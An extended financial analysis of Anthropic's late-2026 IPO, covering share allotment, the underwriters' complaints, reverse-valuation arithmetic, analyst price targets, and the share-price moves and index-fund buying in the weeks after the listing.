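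Suppose a fund wants 3 million shares and thinks they are worth $95 each. If the banks allot it 1 million at $83, it can buy the other 2 million at $97 and pay an average of $92.33, which is below its valuation. If it is allotted none, it has to pay $97 for all of them, so it waits. Strictly speaking, the fund should refuse to pay $97 for a share it values at $95 in either case, but fund managers often think in terms of average cost. If many of them do, leaving half the funds out of the allotment could have reduced buying on Thursday and Friday.

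The banks' preference for existing backers could have had a similar effect. Those investors already owned Anthropic shares and may not have wanted more after the IPO. Some funds also have limits on how much of their money they can put into one company. The investors with the most room to buy were therefore probably those who had received no shares in the IPO.

A simpler explanation is that funds had ordered more shares than they wanted. Much of the $400 billion of unfilled orders was never real demand, so anyone who expected it all to turn into buying on the exchange was likely to be disappointed, however the banks had divided the shares.

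The recovery late on Friday fits this view fairly well. Funds had ordered shares at $83, and buyers appeared when the price came within 5 cents of that. Some were probably funds that had missed out in the IPO and could now buy at almost the price they had first wanted. Singh made the related point that eagerness to own the company at $83 was weak evidence of how many investors wanted it at $111.50. The recovery could also have come from traders who had placed orders just above a well-known price, or from short sellers taking profits.

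Nobody has published figures showing who sold on Friday, but the likeliest sellers were institutions, people who had bought on Thursday, and Anthropic's own staff. Individuals who had received IPO shares had a reason to keep them, because many brokers punish "flipping", which means selling such shares soon after receiving them. Almazora reported that if customers sell within 15 days, Fidelity bars them from future IPOs for six months after a first offence and permanently after a third. Robinhood may block people from its next offerings for 60 days if they sell within 30, while Schwab had no such policy for Anthropic. These rules don't apply to institutions or to people who bought on the exchange, although banks can give a fund fewer shares next time if it sells quickly.

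### The banks' complaints about Anthropic

Critics also accused the banks of poor planning. Driebusch and colleagues wrote that Anthropic and its advisers knew that listing during the worst turbulence AI stocks had yet seen was a risk, but had not expected a "perfect storm". Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley declined to comment to Reuters on their handling of the offering, but several people who worked on the deal spoke to its reporters anonymously and mostly blamed Anthropic.

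They told Wang and Vinn that the timetable was too short and that Anthropic shared its financial projections late and made last-minute changes. Anthropic told some of its 22 banks to put no more than four people on the deal, all senior. One person thought the company was worried about leaks, and said the banks had found a way around the limit. Anthropic also gave most banks their documents through NetRoadshow, a website that records who opens each page and doesn't let them save copies, but leaks to the press continued.

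Anthropic also asked senior officers at some banks to sign agreements barring the main members of the deal team from working with its competitors for six months after the listing. The competitors included OpenAI, the coding company Cursor, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Companies normally avoid such conflicts by hiring different banks from their rivals. When the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft both listed in 2019, for example, a bank could choose one of them. Anthropic was selling so many shares, and needed so many banks to sell them, that it tried to restrict individual bankers instead. One banker who refused to sign said it was hard to find people who could promise to stay away from companies planning their own offerings.

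The worst confusion came the night before the roadshow began, when a law firm sent the banks a document with the wrong price range and number of shares, then told them to ignore it. Dina reported that the correct version arrived at about 2 a.m., leaving the banks a few hours to approve it before Anthropic filed it with the SEC.

Most of this probably had no effect on the share price. Investors never had to rely on the mistaken document, and they still ordered several times the number of shares on sale. The late projections could have mattered more. Banks use a company's forecasts to help investors estimate what it is worth, and investors who have had less time to study them may disagree more and change their minds more quickly. That might have contributed to both Thursday's jump and Friday's fall, but the people who complained did not claim that it had. They also had an interest in blaming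 their client, since their own work was being criticized.

Two decisions are more likely to have affected Friday's price. One was to enlarge the offering. Counting the greenshoe, investors received about 178 million more shares than Anthropic had first planned to offer, which used up $14.8 billion of demand that might otherwise have supported the price once trading began. The increase was still a good decision for Anthropic, which received all the extra money except any part that went to the founders.

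The other factor was the date of the listing. Many companies had already moved their IPOs to 2027, according to Reuters, and Anthropic had enough cash to do the same. New shareholders would probably have been better off if it had waited for a calmer market. But a delay could easily have cost Anthropic money. If it had planned to set its price two days later, it would have been asking investors for more than $80 billion on the evening of a 5.3% fall in the Nasdaq Composite, and it might have had to accept a lower price or postpone the sale.

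The lead banks' fees did not depend on how the shares traded. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each earned $113 million, according to Chittum (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*. Ritter thought that Anthropic and SpaceX could both dictate unusual terms because banks badly wanted their business, and that few later companies, except perhaps OpenAI, would be able to do the same.

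## What would have to come true for Anthropic to be worth $1.5 trillion?

The offer price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. For a buyer at that price to earn 10% a year over five years, Anthropic would need about $387 billion in annual revenue by late 2031 and would have to keep a quarter of it as profit. That revenue is nearly six times its third-quarter 2026 revenue projected over a year. Anthropic has so far grown much faster than this would require, but it has never made a profit close to that size. Modest changes in the assumptions change the answer a great deal, and published valuations run from $144 billion to $3 trillion.

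### Why published sales multiples differ

Investors usually compare a company's price with its profit. Anthropic has no steady profit yet, so most investors used a sales multiple, which is a company's value divided by its yearly revenue. Reuters put Anthropic's multiple at about 40, based on revenue over the past twelve months.

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.3 billion. Armstrong (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, reported that quarterly growth rose to 132% after a price cut in November 2025, which would put revenue in the last quarter of 2025 at about $2.0 billion. The four quarters add up to $35.3 billion. Forty times that is $1.41 trillion, which matches the top of Anthropic's original price range. The multiple of 40 may therefore date from before the company set its final price. At $83 a share, the multiple was 42 on the fully diluted valuation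 and 31 on market capitalisation.

| Revenue used | Amount | Multiple of market capitalisation ($1.11 trillion) | Multiple of fully diluted valuation ($1.49 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last four quarters | $35.3 billion | 31 | 42 |
| Third quarter times four | $67.8 billion | 16 | 22 |
| Run-rate at the end of October | $81 billion | 14 | 18 |
| One analyst's forecast for 2027 | $137 billion | 8 | 11 |
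| Forecast for 2028 | $190 to $200 billion | 6 | 8 |

The trailing figure is out of date for a company growing this fast, because revenue in the oldest of the four quarters was an eighth of revenue in the latest. The run-rate is more current, but customers who pay by usage can cut their spending at any time. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four is a reasonable compromise, which gives about 22.

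Multiples based on forecast revenue are the lowest and the easiest to get wrong. Euronext's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast* described investors' thinking in August. Outlook Business noted that people often use revenue multiples for fast-growing software companies, but seldom base them on revenue two years ahead. Backers of the chipmaker Cerebras also looked two years ahead before its listing this year, and SpaceX's projections extended to 2029.

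Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, offered a calculator that estimates Anthropic's value in 2028 by multiplying its revenue that year by its profit margin and by what investors will pay for each dollar of profit. With $195 billion of revenue, a 25% margin and a price of 25 times profit, Anthropic would be worth $1.2 trillion. Anyone who bought at $83 would have lost money by 2028, even though revenue would have nearly tripled.

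### How other companies compare

The figures for Nvidia and Microsoft date from the ends of earlier financial years, before this autumn's market swings. SpaceX's revenue is a press estimate that leaves out xAI, the AI company it bought in February.

| Company | Value | Yearly revenue | Sales multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, June 2026 | $1.77 trillion | About $16 billion (2025) | Roughly 110 |
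| OpenAI, spring 2026 | $852 billion | About $24 billion (monthly revenue times 12) | 35 |
| Anthropic at $83 | $1.49 trillion | $67.8 billion (third quarter times four) | 22 |
| Nvidia, January 2026 | About $4.5 trillion | $216 billion | 21 |
| Microsoft, June 2025 | $3.7 trillion | $282 billion | 13 |

Anthropic looks cheap beside the two companies most like it in age and growth. PitchBook (2026) reached a similar view before the listing, scoring Anthropic's business 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI's 4.8. OpenAI has since had trouble raising money. According to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), it has lowered the valuation it is seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. But if investors are overpaying for all AI developers, Anthropic can be cheaper than OpenAI and still be overpriced.

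Nvidia's shares trade at a similar multiple of sales, 21, but cost less than 40 times profit because the company keeps more than half of its revenue as profit. Anthropic's shares would cost 88 times profit even with a 25% margin, which it hasn't reached. Its price therefore makes sense only if revenue grows a great deal.

### Working backwards from the price

A reverse valuation starts with the price and asks what the company would have to earn to justify it:

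Revenue needed = price today × (1 + yearly return)^years ÷ (profit multiple × profit margin)

American shares have returned about 10% a year over the long run. At that rate, $1.5 trillion would grow to about $2.4 trillion in five years. If investors in 2031 pay 25 times yearly profit, as they often do for large, successful technology companies, Anthropic would need a profit of $97 billion to be worth that much. Microsoft made $102 billion in its 2025 financial year. With a 25% margin after tax, Anthropic would need $387 billion of revenue, so its revenue would have to grow by about 42% a year from $67.8 billion.

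The table varies the margin and the profit multiple and keeps everything else the same. Each cell gives the revenue needed, then the yearly growth.

| Profit margin | 15 times profit | 25 times profit | 35 times profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1,074 billion, 74% | $644 billion, 57% | $460 billion, 47% |
| 25% | $644 billion, 57% | $387 billion, 42% | $276 billion, 32% |
| 35% | $460 billion, 47% | $276 billion, 32% | $197 billion, 24% |

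The easiest combination is less likely than it looks. Investors pay 35 times profit when they expect a company to keep growing quickly, and by 2031 they might not expect that of a company that had grown by an average of 24%.

A 25% margin after tax is about 32% before American federal tax, so Anthropic's total costs could be no more than 68 cents per dollar of revenue. In the third quarter they were $1.03. If costs other than compute fell from 45 cents to 25, Anthropic could spend 43 cents on compute, which would mean about $2.30 of revenue for each dollar spent on compute. In its best quarter so far, it brought in $2.08.

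Dilution raises the target further. The fully diluted count already includes existing options and Amazon's notes, but Anthropic will keep paying staff in shares and may sell more to fund its computing. If the number of shares grew by 2% a year, the company would have to be worth almost $2.7 trillion in 2031 for each share to earn the same return. It would then need $427 billion of revenue, or growth of about 45% a year. The growth needed falls to 33% if the calculation starts from the market capitalisation of $1.11 trillion, but that starting value leaves out billions of shares that Anthropic will probably have to issue.

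Few companies of this size have grown so quickly for so long. Apple's revenue was $65 billion in 2010 and grew an average of 29% a year over the next five years, while the iPhone became the world's most profitable product. Nvidia's revenue grew faster, from $61 billion to $216 billion in two years, thanks to the same AI boom that Anthropic depends on.

The revenue target also rises with the share price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported a closing price of $119.68 in early December. A buyer at that price would need Anthropic's revenue to grow 52% a year, to about $555 billion.

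### What analysts and academics think it is worth

金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) reported that Aswath Damodaran, a New York University finance professor well known for his public valuations of companies, valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion in late October. He used a discounted cash flow model, which forecasts the cash a company will produce and marks down each future dollar for time and risk. At his discount rate of 9.74%, a dollar in 2036 is worth about 39 cents today. He expected revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, with an operating margin of 27.5%. He also assumed that each extra $3 of yearly revenue would require $1 of investment, for a total of about $310 billion over the decade.

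Damodaran's estimate is about $82 a share, almost exactly the price Anthropic chose three weeks later. It was the middle of a very wide range, since he thought 2036 revenue could be anywhere from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, started from a first-half operating loss of more than $8 billion instead of the reported $0.7 billion, apparently because he removed only the convertible-note charge from the net loss. The difference hardly affects his valuation, which depends on profits ten years away.

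Morningstar valued Anthropic at $1.7 trillion (Khan, 2026, *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion*). Its central forecast is that revenue will grow by 47% a year for five years, reaching about $360 billion in 2031 if 2026 revenue is around $52.5 billion. In the optimistic case, revenue grows by more than 60% a year, Anthropic takes 14% of all spending on software and IT services within five years, and the company is worth slightly more than $3 trillion. In the pessimistic case, revenue grows by 22% a year and the company is worth $500 billion.

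Morningstar's sales multiples seem inconsistent. Khan gave the central valuation as 13 times 2027 sales and the optimistic one as 26 times. Dividing each valuation by its multiple gives 2027 revenue of $131 billion in the central case but only $115 billion in the optimistic one. Either one of the multiples is wrong or they were calculated on different bases.

The research firm New Constructs was far more negative. It worked backwards from the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic was then expected to seek, and calculated that Anthropic would need $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035 to justify it (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). That is about 1.4 times the current combined revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle. The figure is so high largely because New Constructs assumed that Anthropic would keep only 10% of revenue as operating profit after tax.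 With a 25% margin, a company could earn the same profit on $1.4 trillion of revenue, which is still huge but within Damodaran's range for 2036.

New Constructs' lowest estimate, $144 billion, is hard to defend. It assumes Anthropic makes $89 billion of operating profit after tax in 2035. At a modest 15 times that profit, the company would then be worth $1.3 trillion, or about $570 billion today at a 10% discount rate. To reach $144 billion, New Constructs must expect Anthropic to spend enormous sums before then, or investors to pay very little for its profits. The middle estimate of $1.1 trillion, which assumes revenue grows by 36% a year from 2028, is more useful as a sceptical view.

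Analysts at banks and brokers have mostly recommended buying the shares. CLSA, a Hong Kong broker, is one of the more cautious, with a "hold" rating and a target of $105. The target is 25 times its forecast 2028 profit of $4.21 a share, according to 金融界's *大行评级｜里昂：首予Anthropic“持有”评级及目标价105美元* (2026). With 18 billion shares, that is a total profit of $76 billion. If revenue that year were $200 billion, the profit margin would have to be 38%, so CLSA must expect higher revenue, very high margins or both. It forecasts revenue of $520 billion in 2030. New Street Research has the same target and expects revenue of more than $500 billion in 2030, but it recommends buying the shares, according to Seyfferth's *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar* (2026).

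Patrick Walravens of Citizens set a target of $125 and forecast revenue of $52.5 billion for 2026 and $137 billion for 2027, according to 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026). He liked that all seven co-founders still help run the company and that Claude can run on four main types of chip, which makes it less dependent on any one supplier. David Hynes of Canaccord set a higher target of $135, according to 新浪财经's *Canaccord首次覆盖Anthropic给予“买入”评级* (2026). The brokerage Wedbush set its target at $120, according to EconoTimes' *Wedbush Initiates Anthropic Coverage With Outperform Rating, Sets $120 Target* (2026).

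The table converts all of these to the same 18 billion shares.

| Valuation | Total | Per share | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Constructs, lowest | $144 billion | $8 | 20% growth a year from 2028 |
| Morningstar, pessimistic | $500 billion | $28 | 22% growth a year for five years |
| New Constructs, middle | $1.1 trillion | $61 | 36% growth a year from 2028 |
| Damodaran | $1.48 trillion | $82 | $1 trillion of revenue in 2036 |
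| Morningstar, central | $1.7 trillion | $94 | 47% growth a year for five years |
| CLSA and New Street | $1.89 trillion | $105 | More than $500 billion of revenue in 2030 |
| Wedbush | $2.16 trillion | $120 | Not reported |
| Citizens | $2.25 trillion | $125 | $137 billion of revenue in 2027 |
| Canaccord | $2.43 trillion | $135 | AI takes over work that companies now pay people to do |
| Morningstar, optimistic | $3 trillion | $167 | More than 60% growth a year for five years |

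Brokers' price targets normally look about a year ahead, while Damodaran and Morningstar estimated what the company is worth now. Discounted at 10% a year, a $105 target is worth about $95 today, almost the same as Morningstar's central estimate. By 1 December, MarketWatch had counted at least a dozen "buy" ratings, three neutral ones and no "sell" ratings. Brokers rarely tell clients to sell, so the lack of a "sell" rating is weak evidence that the shares are cheap.

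Some fund managers preferred to wait. Kaush Amin of US Bank Asset Management told Reuters that the price "assumes years of rapid growth" and recommended judging Anthropic on its results as a public company. David Miller of Catalyst Funds said investors still believed in AI but were becoming choosier about what they would pay for it.

In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, raised a more basic objection. He thinks nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago, and that careful arithmetic only hides the guesswork. The table of margins and multiples supports him, since all nine combinations are defensible and the revenue they require varies more than fivefold. But an investor deciding whether to buy at $83 can still use a reverse valuation to see what she would be betting on, even though she can't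 use it to work out what Anthropic is worth.

### The case for the price

The simplest argument for the valuation is growth. An increase of 42% a year is about 9% a quarter, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in its disappointing third quarter. If revenue reaches the $190 billion to $200 billion forecast for 2028, it would then need to grow by only about 26% a year to reach $387 billion in 2031.

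Anthropic also has plenty of room to sell more to existing customers and to find new ones. Khan pointed out that the Fortune 500 companies that spend at least $100,000 a year on Claude give Anthropic less than 0.1% of their total spending, and that almost half of the Fortune 500 are not yet active customers. Because cloud companies also sell Claude, Anthropic can grow without hiring salespeople at the same rate.

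To reach several hundred billion dollars in revenue, Anthropic will probably have to do work that companies now pay people to do. Sina Finance reported Hynes's argument that companies can pay for AI that does whole tasks out of their wage budgets, which are much larger than their software budgets. American employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, and $387 billion is about 3% of that.

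How people use Claude offers some early evidence for this. Armstrong found in the prospectus that business users who don't use Claude Code spend less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of users, who do use it, spend about $1,500. Anthropic would need 21.5 million customers spending $1,500 a month to bring in $387 billion a year. The world has perhaps 30 million professional software developers, and many of them use rival products or would never spend that much. So other professions would have to start using AI as heavily as programmers do now. Even if they do, competition could pass most of the savings on to customers in lower prices.

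Margins have improved as well. Damodaran calculated that compute costs fell from more than 250% of revenue to 48% by the second quarter, although they rose to 58% in the third. Anthropic has cash equal to a sixth of its valuation at the offer price, which gives it time to reduce its costs if they rise again, although its compute commitments are far larger than its cash.

### The case against, and how well it holds up

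Quarterly revenue growth fell by two-thirds between the second and third quarters. Damodaran attributed this to OpenAI gaining ground, a shortage of computing capacity and some companies switching to cheaper open models. If growth kept shrinking by two-thirds every quarter, revenue over the next four quarters would be only about $82 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors estimated what somebody who bought shares with Anthropic valued at $2 trillion would earn after a similar slowdown. If Anthropic brought in about $82 billion next year and then grew as fast as Google's parent, Alphabet, did in its best ten years from a similar size, the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over the decade. US government bonds paid about 5%. If next year's revenue were $193 billion instead, the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year. At the actual offer price, each return would be about three percentage points higher,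 so even the lower revenue figure would produce returns that roughly matched or beat bonds.

The slow case already looks too gloomy. It was published in October, before Anthropic disclosed a run-rate of $81 billion, and for it to come true, revenue would now have to stop growing almost at once. A shortage of capacity, which new data centres can fix, is also less worrying than losing customers to OpenAI, which would be a lasting problem.

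**Compute bills.** These are a stronger objection than the slowdown. Anthropic's fixed compute contracts help profits when revenue grows faster than the bills, as it did in the second quarter. But if revenue grew by only 42% a year, it would average around $180 billion a year between late 2027 and the end of 2030, and existing commitments average $117 billion a year, nearly two-thirds of that revenue. Anthropic can cancel some of them, notably the SpaceX deal. If it keeps them all, it needs to grow faster than 42% in the early years to have any chance of a 25% margin, and it will also need more computing than it has ordered so far.

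ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) warned of a price war, competition from open-source models and doubts among finance chiefs about whether AI pays for itself. New Constructs went further and concluded that Anthropic had no "viable business". If the price of a typical task fell by 35% a year, customers would have to more than double the number of tasks they buy each year for revenue to grow by 42%.

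So far they have bought many more. According to Armstrong, each new Claude model cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%, and quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132% after the price cut of November 2025. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when something gets cheaper and people use so much more of it that they spend more in total. But the price cut came with a better model, Opus 4.5, so it is impossible to tell how much of the growth came from the lower price. Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, threaten Anthropic most on simple tasks, where customers may not care which model is best. Anthropic is safer on long and difficult tasks, where a mistake can cost the customer more than the model does.

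**Customers can switch.** Models more than six months old bring in less than 20% of Anthropic's revenue, and Armstrong compared the business to Hollywood, where a studio is only as good as its next film. Most customers probably move from an old Claude model to a new one rather than leave, but the low share from older models still means that Anthropic can't stop paying to train new ones. Investors should therefore treat training as a permanent cost.

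The net revenue retention of about 900% described earlier counts in Anthropic's favour. Armstrong gave the previous record for a listed software company as Snowflake's 189% in 2019. But Anthropic's figure leaves out individual subscribers and counts only customers that meet certain conditions. High retention during a boom also doesn't prove that customers will stay. Damodaran noted that Anthropic's claim that companies will find Claude too useful to drop is still untested, and that companies may cut AI spending in a recession. Morningstar gave Anthropic only a "narrow" moat, meaning that it expects the company's competitive advantage to last about ten years rather than twenty.

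### Is this a bubble?

Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, and The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026) acknowledged that a $1 trillion listing looks on its face like a bubble. But quarterly revenue, which was $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, had grown 45-fold by the listing, while the valuation had grown 24-fold. Investors therefore paid 22 times annualised sales at the offer price, down from 41 times in March 2025.

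This is evidence against a bubble driven purely by excitement, but investors can overpay for real growth. In March 2000 Cisco, which makes equipment that connects computer networks, was briefly the world's most valuable company, worth about $550 billion, or 29 times its revenue that financial year. Its customers were real and its revenue has since tripled, yet its shares lost more than 80% of their value and did not return to their peak until December 2025. Cisco was also solidly profitable at the time, which Anthropic is not.

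Anthropic's price is therefore high but not absurd. At $83 a share, buyers needed the company to grow faster than almost any other of its size has, and to earn margins it has not reached. At $120, they need it to do better than most of the published forecasts.

### What would show either side wrong

The first test will be the fourth-quarter results. Citizens' forecast for 2026 implies fourth-quarter revenue of $19.2 billion, while CLSA's implies about $21.4 billion. At its October pace, Anthropic would bring in $20.3 billion without further growth, so a result below that would suggest that customers had cut back.

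To stay on the 42% path, revenue would have to reach $24 billion in the third quarter of 2027. Citizens expects an average of $34 billion a quarter that year. If Anthropic fell short of $24 billion despite having plenty of computing capacity, optimists could no longer blame a shortage, and the offer price would look too high. If it passed $34 billion, the slowdown of mid-2026 would look temporary.

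Revenue alone can't settle the argument about profit. New Constructs would be wrong about the business if Anthropic made an operating profit over a full year, counting pay in shares as a cost, while prices kept falling. The optimists' case would be much weaker if revenue doubled but Anthropic still earned less than $2 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, because it would be growing without getting any closer to a 25% margin.

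## What moved the shares in the weeks after the debut?

Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price on 24 November, their fourth day of trading, then rose 48% in six sessions to close at $121.04 on 3 December. The wider market accounts for only a small part of that rise. Purchases by index funds and news about cryptography probably helped, though neither obviously justifies a gain of this size. So few shares could trade that modest changes in demand may have moved the price a long way. More shares come onto the market from 15 December, when the first large lock-up release takes place.

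### Below the offer price and back above $120

| Date | Closing price | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 23 November | About $87.60 | −1.5% | Nvidia reinstated its chief executive and AI stocks rallied |
| Tuesday 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% | First fall below $83, with no clear cause |
| Wednesday 25 November | About $82.80 | +1% | Probably the day of the lowest price so far, $73.85 |
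| Friday 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | Indexes and chip stocks rose |
| Monday 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | Encryption rumours, Dario Amodei's proposals to Congress, MSCI funds' deadline |
| Tuesday 1 December | Between $106.45 and $111.78 | Up | Record close |
| Wednesday 2 December | $111.78 | Up | Technology companies called for faster adoption of new encryption |
| Thursday 3 December | $121.04 | +8.3% | Security stocks jumped and Bitcoin fell |
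| Friday 4 December | About $112.60 in mid-morning | −7% | Record high of $124.17, then a sharp fall |

Some of these prices are calculated from reported figures. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) gave Tuesday's close and its low of $75.61. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) put the day's fall at 6.5%, so the shares must have closed at about $87.60 on Monday. On the Monday after Thanksgiving they rose 15.86% to $106.45, which implies a Friday close of $91.88. Friday's rise of 10.98% in turn implies a close of about $82.80 on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, 20 cents below the offer price. *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (EconoTimes, 2026) quoted $91.88 as a price from before Monday's opening, but it matches the calculated Friday close.

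The closing price that EconoTimes published for 3 December, $119.68, was also premature, since the article appeared at about 1 p.m. in New York, before the market closed. AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) gives the final figure of $121.04.

Nobody found a good explanation for the fall on 24 November. The technology analyst Dan Ives, quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026), said "Anthropic remains bumpy as investors add risk to other names." That would also fit Monday's trading, when Nvidia's shares jumped and Anthropic's slipped. Investors may have been selling a share that had held up fairly well to buy others that had fallen further. One analyst called the drop "the real price discovery", according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026), while Canaccord, Oppenheimer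 and Wedbush stayed positive about the company.

A greenshoe is meant for dips like this one. If the underwriters had not exercised the option early, they could have closed their short position by buying up to 147 million shares on the market below $83. At Tuesday's low, they would have made about $1.1 billion. The early exercise probably made the dip somewhat deeper, but Anthropic kept the money from those shares. The price was almost back at $83 by Wednesday evening.

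### What news came with the rebound?

Anthropic's shares rose 11% on Friday during a broad recovery in which the Nasdaq Composite gained 2.31% and chip stocks also rose, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). On Monday the shares rose 16% and the index another 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The market would have explained the shares' fall on 20 November if they normally move 1.6 times as much as the index. At that ratio, it accounts for only 3.7 points of Friday's gain and 2.3 points of Monday's, so most of both gains must have had another cause.

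Developments in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, may have helped move the shares. The New York Post reported that investors expected Anthropic to announce a way of breaking a powerful form of encryption, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 30 November four papers presented results that Anthropic said an internal Claude research model had discovered. The internet company Cloudflare called the work theoretical and said it affected no system in use. Two days later Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and five other companies urged everyone to move faster to "post-quantum" encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. US agencies confirmed that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

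Investors took the news seriously. EconoTimes reported that at midday on 3 December Cloudflare was up 17.1%, the security company Palo Alto Networks was up 16.9% and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was down 8.5%. The news is therefore the most likely reason for Anthropic's 8% gain that day. It explains Monday's move less well, because most of the news was still rumour then. Anthropic also earns nothing directly from finding a flaw in cryptography, and benefits only if customers conclude that its models are better than they had thought.

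Monday's other big story should, if anything, have worried shareholders. Dario Amodei asked Congress to make AI developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train the next ones, and said Anthropic would delay its own next large training run by at least six weeks. Wedbush expected little effect on revenue or computing costs in the near term, according to a headline in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Joins Direxion's Trillions ETF* (2026). That may have given shareholders a reason not to sell, but it doesn't explain why buyers would pay 16% more.

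Ives, now at Yorkville Ives & Co., predicted on Monday that the shares would reach $120 by the end of the year. They reached that price on Thursday, a day after closing above $111.50, the price of the first trade. That close put the company's fully diluted valuation above the $2 trillion that investors had talked about over the summer.

On Friday 4 December the shares reached $124.17 soon after the opening, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m., according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. 东方财富网's *Anthropic日内跌幅扩大至7%* (2026) reported that the loss soon reached 7%. By 8 December the shares were at roughly $117, about 20% above their first close, according to Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November*. Moadel gave a market value of $905 billion, which presumably leaves out part of Anthropic's stock, since it would cover only 7.8 billion shares at that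 price. All 13.37 billion outstanding shares would be worth about $1.56 trillion.

### How much do index funds have to buy?

An index fund copies a list of shares, so it has to buy a company's shares when the index provider adds them, whatever the price. The provider announces the date in advance. Funds mostly buy at the close of the last session before the change, because the index adds the shares at that closing price.

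| Index | Date of entry | Rule for new listings |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI Global Standard | 1 December | Early entry for very large companies |
| Bloomberg US indexes | 2 December | Larger than the 500th member for the first five trading days |
| Nasdaq-100 | 21 December | "Fast Entry" after as few as 15 trading days |
| FTSE Russell global indexes | 21 December | Early entry for very large companies |
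| S&P 500 | November 2027 at the earliest | 12 months of trading |

Funds that track MSCI indexes had to buy by the close on Monday 30 November, the day the shares rose most. The timing suggests that their buying raised the price, but MSCI had announced the date ten days before, so traders had time to buy first and sell to the funds later. The price also rose on each of the next three days. If the funds had pushed it above what other investors would pay, it should have fallen once they finished buying.

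Nasdaq confirmed late on 3 December that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100, under the same rules that let SpaceX in earlier in 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Anthropic would have completed 15 trading days on 10 December, but Nasdaq combined its entry with the index's yearly reshuffle. Investment products holding more than $800 billion follow the Nasdaq-100. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cited an estimate that they would buy about $6 billion of Anthropic shares, including $4.5 billion by the Invesco QQQ fund alone. Bloomberg Intelligence expected $4.6 billion, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

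At $121.04 a share, those sums would buy between 38 and 50 million shares. About 118 million shares had traded by early afternoon on 3 December, so the funds need less than half of a normal day's volume. Research on older cases also suggests a small effect. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that joining the S&P 500 raised a share's price by an average of more than 7% in the 1990s but less than 1% in the 2010s, as traders learned to anticipate the funds' purchases.

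Reuters reported a far bigger claim on 20 November. Intropic, a London firm that analyses index changes, estimated that index-tracking funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. Reuters did not say what the 30% was a percentage of. Intropic must have meant the free float, because 30% of all 13.37 billion shares outstanding is 4 billion, three and a half times as many as Anthropic and the founders sold in the IPO. Thirty per cent of the 1.127 billion shares in the float is 338 million, or about 2.5% of the company, worth $30 billion at that Friday's close and $41 billion at $121.04.

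Even on this reading, the estimate looks like an upper limit. Nasdaq-100 funds would account for at most 50 million of the 338 million shares, and funds that follow MSCI, FTSE Russell and smaller indexes would have to account for the rest. Alex Chinco and Sammon estimate that investors who copy an index, including institutions that do so without a fund, own about a third of the American stock market. But many of them follow the S&P 500, so they have no reason to buy Anthropic yet.

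They may have to wait longer than a year. S&P also normally requires a company's reported profits over the last four quarters to total more than zero. Anthropic lost $120.9 billion over its last four reported quarters, according to StockAnalysis.com's *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Price, Chart & News*. Most of that loss came from revaluing Amazon's convertible notes, which produces a larger loss when the share price rises. Until most of the notes have converted, a strong share price could therefore help keep Anthropic out of the S&P 500.

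### When can existing holders sell?

The first large lock-up release comes on 15 December, when up to 303 million securities become eligible for sale, according to EconoTimes. A second release, also of up to 303 million, follows on 5 January 2027. Anthropic's staff could already sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading.

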